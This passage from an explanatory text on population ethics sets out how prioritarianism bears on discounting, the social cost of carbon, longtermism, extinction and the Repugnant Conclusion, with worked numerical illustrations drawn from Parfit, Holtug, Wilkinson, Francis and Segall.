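where *γ* measures the degree of priority. It is 1 for the logarithm and 2 for −1/*w*. Take someone who consumes $10,000 a year, with growth of 2 percent and the study's central settings. This person's well-being grows by about 0.67 percent a year, so the rate is about 2.67 percent, not far from the usual 3 percent. If consumption instead fell by 2 percent a year, the rate would be about −2.67 percent, and a dollar would count for more the later it came. Pure time preference would still reduce the weight of those poorer generations.

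The social cost of carbon is the loss of present consumption that would be as bad as the harm from emitting one more ton of carbon dioxide. Adler and colleagues calculated it with RICE, a climate and economic model that divides the world into regions. They compared utilitarianism with a pure time preference of 1 percent to prioritarianism with none. For prioritarianism, they set *γ* at 1 and measured well-being from a baseline of $500 of consumption a year, roughly the level of extreme poverty.

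The prioritarian cost was higher than the utilitarian cost whenever *η* was at least 0.5, whether the sacrifice was measured in the consumption of Americans, of Africans or of the world as a whole. When Americans bore the sacrifice, the prioritarian cost ranged from about $2,000 to $5,100 a ton in 2015 dollars, and the utilitarian cost was also large. Both costs were much lower when Africans bore the sacrifice, because taking a dollar from a poor person does more harm than taking one from a rich person.

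Removing pure time preference raises the social cost of carbon, while adding priority tends to lower it when those who pay now are poorer than those who benefit later. The first effect was larger in this model, so the results do not mean that priority itself favours future people. Adler and colleagues also found that a *γ* of only 0.3 was enough to prevent the extreme costs, above $10,000 a ton, that utilitarianism can produce without pure time preference. Economists sometimes defend pure time preference because it prevents such heavy demands on people alive now, but some priority for the worse off can prevent them without discounting anyone's wellbeing because of when they live.

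The model assumes that every region's economy keeps growing, and it leaves out inequality within regions. If climate change stopped growth in poor countries, future people there would have a stronger claim than the study implies. The study also takes population size as fixed.

Anthoff and Emmerling (2016), in *Inequality and the Social Cost of Carbon*, separate aversion to inequality over time from aversion to inequality between regions, so an analyst can choose a different strength for each. The Priority View gives no reason to choose different strengths, because a person's level of well-being has the same importance wherever and whenever they live.

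### The claims of today's poor

Hupfer, in *Bednets versus Rocket Ships*, argues that longtermism could lead to the systematic neglect of people who are badly off now. She cites figures from Greaves and MacAskill, according to which $100 spent on bednets against malaria saves about 0.025 lives, whereas $100 would produce around 300,000 additional lives if spent on deflecting asteroids and 200 million if spent on preparing for pandemics. A single decision to fund asteroid deflection or pandemic preparation may harm nobody, but if donors repeatedly make that choice, resources will move away from people in low-income countries. Hupfer compares this to a law that does not mention a minority but gradually diverts resources from it to its neighbours. After ten years, we could reasonably say that the law had seriously harmed the minority.

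Longtermists might reply that we must not cause serious harm in the near term. Hupfer thinks this rule is either too strong or too weak. If it is absolute, it forbids repeatedly favouring the future and so undermines longtermism. If high enough stakes can override it, they always will, because tens of trillions of future lives may be at stake.

The figures she cites count lives that would otherwise never exist, so they exaggerate the conflict in choices where the same people will exist anyway. But the objection also applies to those choices, because 10,000 future people for each living person is still a large ratio. Giving priority to today's poor does not remove the objection, because with −1/*w*, a small benefit to someone at 10 counts as much as 100 equal benefits to people at 100, but less than 10,000 of them.

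Schmidt and Barrett offer longtermists a more practical defence. Pandemics harm disadvantaged people most, so preventing them serves justice now as well as later. They also cite an argument by Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley that most efforts to reduce the risk of extinction would pass rich countries' cost-benefit tests even if only living people counted. That argument is weaker than it sounds as a reply to Hupfer, because a project could pass those tests and still do far less for the poor than bednets would. Rich countries will spend millions of dollars to prevent one death among their own citizens, while Hupfer's figures imply that bednets can save a life for about $4,000.

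Prioritarians can also reply that the affluent should pay for spending on the future, because taking a dollar from an affluent person's consumption is much less bad, morally, than taking one from a malaria programme. They can therefore support this spending and still object to taking the money from the poor. This reply does not help a charity with a fixed budget that must choose between the present poor and future people.

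### Wilkinson's results

Wilkinson (2023), in *How to neglect the long term*, shows that anyone who rejects longtermism regardless of the facts must give up much more than utilitarianism or the other contested moral theories that critics often say it depends on. He also drops the assumption that the same people will exist whatever we do. In his cases, helping the distant future always changes who lives then.

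One of his proofs needs only a few people, whose lives are either great (level 1) or merely okay (level 0). In the first outcome, a living person is at 1 and two future people are at 0. In the second, the living person is at 0 and two different future people are at 1. A third outcome has the same people as the first, but one of the future people is at 1 instead of 0. The third is better than the first, since it is better for one person and worse for nobody. It also has the same levels as the second, so the two are equally good if it does not matter who is at which level. The second outcome is therefore better than the first.

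To deny this, a critic must claim that people's identities affect how good an outcome is, that making some people better off and no one worse off can fail to make an outcome better, or that "better than" is not transitive. Wilkinson proves that critics who give weight to identities still face a similar problem if they accept the other two principles and agree that any two outcomes with the same number of people are comparable.

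Another of Wilkinson's principles holds that an outcome is better if it has a higher total, a higher average and less variance in well-being. He notes that prioritarians who add up everyone's weighted well-being reject this principle. For example, four people at levels 1, 20, 20 and 20 do better on all three measures than four at 5, 5, 25 and 25, yet all three priority functions favour the second outcome because the first contains someone at 1. But rejecting the principle does not let prioritarians avoid his conclusion about future people. In the proof above, both outcomes have the same two levels of well-being and more people have great lives in the second, so every priority function favours the second.

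Wilkinson then asks whether at most a one in 1,000 chance of improving the distant future could ever be better than a guaranteed benefit to everyone alive now. Critics who say no must accept further unwelcome conclusions. For example, if they grant that a guaranteed improvement to the future can be better, and that "better than" is transitive, they must sometimes refuse any gain in well-being, however large, to avoid a tiny increase in risk.

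Wilkinson's most important result for prioritarians starts from separability. He extends this condition to risky choices, so that events our options do not affect cannot change which option is better. He adds the principles that identities do not matter and that an outcome containing only one person is better if that person is better off. Together with separability, these imply that the value of an outcome is a sum over the people in it. A further principle favours an option if it is at least as likely to reach every level of value and more likely to reach some. It then follows that a small chance of helping the distant future can be better than a certain benefit to the living. Prioritarians who use the Egyptology argument against egalitarians therefore have little basis for rejecting this conclusion.

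The Priority View gives the same result directly if we multiply moral value by probability. Suppose we could either raise one living person from 40 to 80 for certain, or take a one in 1,000 chance of raising 10,000 future people from 80 to 120. If moral value is −1/*w*, the certain benefit adds 0.0125 and the chance adds about 0.042 in expectation, so the chance is more than three times as valuable. If the chance were one in 10,000, the certain benefit would be better. Wilkinson concludes that critics would do better to argue about the facts, such as how many people will live and how likely we are to be able to help them.

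## Weighing when our choice decides how many people will exist

Near the end of *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit compared peace with two nuclear wars, one that kills 99 percent of the world's population and one that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, though he expected most people to think the opposite. He reasoned that the Earth will stay habitable for at least a billion years and civilisation is only a few thousand years old, so extinction now might prevent almost all of civilised history.

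The Priority View, as Parfit left it, cannot explain this judgement. At most it counts the harm to the people the war kills. The people of later centuries will exist only if some of us survive, and his 2012 article excludes comparisons between outcomes in which different people exist.

### Parfit's restriction and its critics

Parfit responded to the claim that priority to the worse off gives us a reason to have children, because possible people who never exist are badly off. He said we should not count them among the badly off. This answers that argument, but a prioritarian can still think that a good new life makes the world better, without thinking that anyone is badly off if that life is never lived.

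The restriction also excludes much more than extinction, including most effects of climate policy on people a century from now. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a milder restriction, which would allow comparisons between any outcomes with the same number of people, even if they are different people.

Philosophers disagree even about those comparisons when chance decides who will exist. Suppose exactly one child will be born, and it is equally likely to be Ann or Bob. Alex Voorhoeve and Marc Fleurbaey proposed an egalitarian view of such cases that considers both how well off people end up and how well off they could expect to be if they exist. Jacob Nebel replied that we should give possible people priority rather than equality. Ann and Bob can never both exist, so it is hard to see which would be worse off than the other. A prioritarian, however, needs to know only how well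 off whichever child is born will be.

The encyclopedia lists Michael Otsuka and Shlomi Segall among the critics of Parfit's restriction. Otsuka argues that no good reason for it fits the rest of Parfit's view. On the Priority View, the importance of a benefit depends only on its size and how well off its recipient is. Defending the restriction on the ground that people who never exist lose nothing, and so have no claim against anyone who does exist, does not fit this view because it relies on comparing what each person would gain or lose under the alternatives.

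In *Future people, the non-identity problem, and person-affecting principles*, Parfit (2017) accepted that there are "existential benefits", which people receive by coming into existence. If these benefits matter, prioritarians have to decide how much weight to give them.

### What a new life adds

In *On Giving Priority to Possible Future People*, Holtug (2007) applies the view without Parfit's restriction. He counts all the well-being in a new person's life, unit by unit from zero. Suppose, for illustration, that the moral value of a life is the square root of its well-being. Creating someone at level 36 then adds 6 to the total value, while raising an existing person from 64 to 100 adds only 2, although both add 36 units of well-being. The new life counts for more because its units fall at lower levels. Holtug gives no special status to merely possible people, and he need not assume that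 existing is better for someone than never existing.

When the same people exist in both outcomes, we can add any constant to the priority function without changing the ranking. When the number of people differs, the constant counts once for every person, so a positive constant favours the larger population and a negative one favours the smaller. The function −1/*w* gives every life a negative value, so if we used it unchanged, an empty world would be better than any world with people in it. Adding 1/25 would make lives above level 25 count in favour of an outcome. The square root function is zero at level zero, where a life is neither worth living nor worth not living.

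Priority to the worse off reduces the claims of future people who will exist anyway and be richer than us. It can have the opposite effect when our choice decides whether they exist. If we value each life at the square root of its well-being, creating someone at 80 adds about 8.9, which is 3.4 times as much as raising a living person from 40 to 80. A utilitarian would count it as only twice as much. But if the living person would go from 0 to 40, creating someone at 80 adds only 1.4 times as much for a prioritarian, and still twice as much for a utilitarian. So whether prioritarians care more than utilitarians about preventing extinction depends on the well-being of the people we could help instead.

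### The repugnant conclusions

Extending the view in this way has a well-known cost. Parfit gave the name "Repugnant Conclusion" to the claim that, for any population of at least ten billion people with very good lives, some much larger population would be better even though its members' lives are barely worth living. Total utilitarians, who add up everyone's well-being, have to accept it, and so does Holtug's prioritarian. Here is a small illustration:

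| Outcome | Total well-being | Sum of square roots |
|---|---|---|
| 10 people at 100 | 1,000 | 100 |
| 101 people at 1 | 101 | 101 |

A total utilitarian would prefer the second outcome only if it had more than 1,000 people at level 1. A prioritarian who values each person's well-being at its square root would prefer it with just 101, although it would then contain only about a tenth as much well-being as the first. Holtug calls this the super-repugnant conclusion. He once thought this conclusion made total utilitarianism the better theory of population, but he changed his mind in 2007.

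His main reason concerns lives that are worse than nothing. Both theories imply that ten billion people in extreme misery would be less bad than a large enough number of people whose lives are only slightly worse than nothing. But that number must be larger for prioritarians, because they give extra weight to the deepest misery.

The square root cannot illustrate this. It has no value below zero, and no concave curve can continue it there, because it is infinitely steep at zero. A curve that works on both sides is

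100 − 100 × 2^(−*w*/100),

which gives 50 for a life at 100, zero for a life at zero and −100 for a life at −100. On this curve, it takes 724 people at level 1 to outweigh ten people at 100, and 1,438 people at −1 to be worse than ten people at −100. A total utilitarian needs 1,001 in each case. Priority makes the first conclusion harder to accept and the second easier.

Holtug suggests that people drawn to prioritarianism will find the negative conclusion more disturbing, since they think it matters more to raise someone from −10 to −1 than from 1 to 10. This may reassure prioritarians, but it gives utilitarians no reason to adopt prioritarianism.

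He has a better argument from what philosophers call the asymmetry. Many people think that adding a miserable life makes the world worse, while adding a happy one does not make it better. Holtug objects that, if this were true, it would be better for everyone to stop having children if even one child would be miserable, because no number of happy lives could compensate. Some defenders of the asymmetry reply that he has misunderstood the sense in which happy lives are neutral. Prioritarians can accept the weaker claim that preventing a life at −100 matters more than creating one at 100. On the curve above, creating both lives makes the world 50 worse, whereas a total utilitarian would be indifferent.

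The weak asymmetry also applies to extinction. Suppose every future life would be at either 100 or −100. A total utilitarian would prefer that nobody came after us only if more than half of those lives were at −100. A prioritarian using the same curve would prefer it if more than a third were.

Holtug uses similar reasoning to deny that prioritarians should favour enormous population growth in practice. He argues that living standards would fall, that resources are unevenly spread, and that many people might end up with lives not worth living or suffer in the resulting conflicts. He may be right, but everyone in the Repugnant Conclusion has a life worth living by stipulation, so his point does not make that conclusion easier to accept.

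### Averages, necessary people and critical levels

Every device that utilitarians have used to escape the Repugnant Conclusion is also available to prioritarians. Holtug finds none of them promising.

One approach is to rank outcomes by the average of people's weighted well-being. Ten people at 100 then rank above any number of people at 1. But averaging violates separability, so whether we should have children would depend on how well off the ancient Egyptians were. It also implies that if everyone were in torment at −100, adding more people at −90 would improve the world.

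Another is to count only people who will exist whatever we choose. This removes the reason to create vast numbers of barely happy people, but also any objection to creating miserable ones, and it makes the loss of future generations irrelevant to how bad extinction would be. Holtug considers a compromise that uses the priority function for people who exist in both outcomes and plain well-being for those who exist in only one. The figures here are an illustration of his argument:

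| Outcome | Pia | Quinn | Rosa |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 64 | 9 | never exists |
| B | 36 | 36 | never exists |
| C | 36 | never exists | 36 |

Suppose the priority function is 20√*w*, so that each unit below 100 counts for more than it would for a utilitarian. Pia and Quinn exist in both A and B, and B is better by 240 to 220. B and C are equally good, since Pia is at the same level in both and Rosa replaces Quinn. C should therefore be better than A. But when we compare A and C directly, only Pia gets the priority weighting, and A is better by 169 to 156. The compromise makes "better than" intransitive because the same units of Quinn's well-being have different values in different comparisons.

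A third device is a critical level of well-being, above which a new life makes the outcome better and below which it makes it worse. Matthew Adler's version subtracts the priority-weighted value of the critical level from each person's contribution. With square-root weighting and a critical level of 25, each contribution falls by 5, so creating someone at 36 adds 1 instead of 6. Someone at level 1 contributes −4, so no number of such people could outweigh ten people at 100. Outweighing those ten would take 505 people at level 26, which is easier to accept.

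The drawback is that adding people whose lives fall between zero and the critical level makes the outcome worse, even though their lives are worth living. If we apply a critical level of 25 to the curve that covers negative lives, creating eight people at level 1 is worse than creating one person at −100. A lower critical level makes such results less likely, but also moves the view back towards the Repugnant Conclusion.

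### Spreading well-being thinly

Prioritarians might be tempted to return to Parfit's restriction and leave these problems to some other theory. Francis (2022), in *The Welfare Diffusion Objection to Prioritarianism*, argues that this would not help. Welfare diffusion means spreading a smaller total of well-being among more people. An illustrative version of Francis's argument needs only two people:

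| Outcome | Eva | Finn | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eva alone | 100 | never exists | 100 |
| Finn added | 100 | 1 | 101 |
| Shared | 50 | 49 | 99 |

Both people exist in the last two outcomes, so even the restricted Priority View applies, and with any substantial degree of priority the shared outcome is better. Now suppose that adding Finn, whose life is worth living, does not make things worse. If "better than" is transitive, Eva alone cannot be at least as good as the shared outcome, because it would then be better than the outcome with Eva at 100 and Finn at 1, and adding Finn would make things worse. So the shared outcome is not worse than Eva alone, even though it has less total well-being and Eva's life is only half as good.

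An egalitarian could say that adding Finn makes things worse because it creates inequality. Prioritarians care only about absolute levels, so they cannot give this reason. If they also accept separability, and think that adding a life at Finn's level makes one world worse, they have to say it makes every world worse.

Critical-level prioritarians do say this about lives at level 1, so Francis repeats the argument with better lives. The first outcome has one person at 1,001. The second adds another person at 100, and the third puts both at 500. Suppose each person contributes the square root of their well-being minus the square root of a critical level of 25. The three outcomes then score 26.6, 31.6 and 34.7. The third is best on this view, although its total well-being is 1,000, compared with 1,001 in the first.

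Francis measures well-being in years of good life. Many prioritarians would rather raise two people from 1 year to 20 than one person from 20 years to 100. If they also think that adding people with lives worth living never makes things worse, they have to accept that thirty billion people with 20 good years each would be no worse than ten billion with 100, a conclusion Francis finds difficult to believe.

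Parfit suggested setting aside cases with different numbers of people, just as we can trust a moral theory about finite amounts of happiness even if it fails for infinite amounts. Francis replies that this would be reasonable if every theory had the same trouble in those cases, but total utilitarianism avoids welfare diffusion. That is an advantage, though total utilitarians still have to accept the Repugnant Conclusion, and Francis grants that every transitive theory of population has some unattractive implication.

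Francis also considers a compromise that gives priority only to people whose welfare is below zero. It avoids welfare diffusion among good lives, but loses much of the Priority View's appeal. If Nagel's two children both have lives worth living, the compromise implies that the family should move to the suburb, as utilitarianism does.

### Equality as a reason against future people

Egalitarians have a different difficulty with extinction. In *The Future of Equality*, Segall (2025) calls it the anti-natalist objection. If later generations will be better off than we are, their existence means that more people are worse off than someone else. As far as equality is concerned, it would then be better if they were never born, which seems absurd to Segall.

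Pluralist egalitarians can reply that the well-being of future people outweighs the inequality. The strength of this reply depends on how they measure well-being. The earlier rule, the average minus four-tenths of the gap, gave 100 if everyone was at 100, and 110 if half were at 100 and half at 200. If the half at 200 is a generation that will exist only if we survive, survival scores higher than extinction. But if the next generation would also be at 100, the score is 100 either way, and extinction counts as no loss. Egalitarians who share Parfit's judgement would therefore need to care about the total as well as the average, and caring about the total leads utilitarians to the Repugnant Conclusion. They would still have to say, as with levelling down, that extinction is good in one respect.

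Arrhenius and Mosquera, in *Positive Egalitarianism Reconsidered*, examine a view that might avoid even this. Negative egalitarians think that relations of inequality are bad. Positive egalitarians agree, and add that relations of equality are good. The difference matters most when the number of people can vary. Suppose that two people are alive now, and that everyone in the future will be equally well off and better off than they are. Four future people would create eight unequal pairs and six equal ones. Ten would create 20 unequal pairs and 45 equal ones. If each pair counts the same, a large and equal future makes the world better even in terms of equality.

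The same arithmetic leads to the objections that Segall discusses in *Why We Should be Negative about Positive Egalitarianism*. People who are equally miserable also form equal pairs, so the view implies that creating them is good in one respect. It also implies that a much larger equal population is better than a smaller one whose members are equal and very satisfied. A positive egalitarian can hold that well-being outweighs these relations of equality, but must still say that a world of equal torment is good in one respect.

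In *The Future of Equality*, Segall combines equality with priority and gives less weight to merely possible people. He also discusses whether future people could complain about inequality at all if their only alternative was never to exist. That would weaken their complaints about being worse off than us, but it would not remove ours about being worse off than them, since we exist either way.

The disagreement between these theories may matter less in a very large world. Christian Tarsney and Teruji Thomas have shown that, when enough people are unaffected by a choice, average utilitarianism gives nearly the same verdicts as a critical-level view, and various egalitarian theories give nearly the same verdicts as prioritarianism. The case of averages is easy to check. If *N* people exist whatever we do and their average level is *m*, adding *n* people with an average of *k* changes the overall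 average by

*n*(*k* − *m*) / (*N* + *n*).

When the unaffected population *N* is much larger than the number of new people *n*, doubling *n* almost doubles the effect, much as it would if we added up how far each new person was above a critical level of *m*. But only about 100 billion people have ever been born, far fewer than the 10¹⁴ who might come after us. The result therefore applies to the whole human future only if the unaffected population includes other beings, such as the animals of the past. If it includes only humans, average utilitarians should care a good deal about how well future people live, but very little about whether there are 10¹³ or 10¹⁴ of them.
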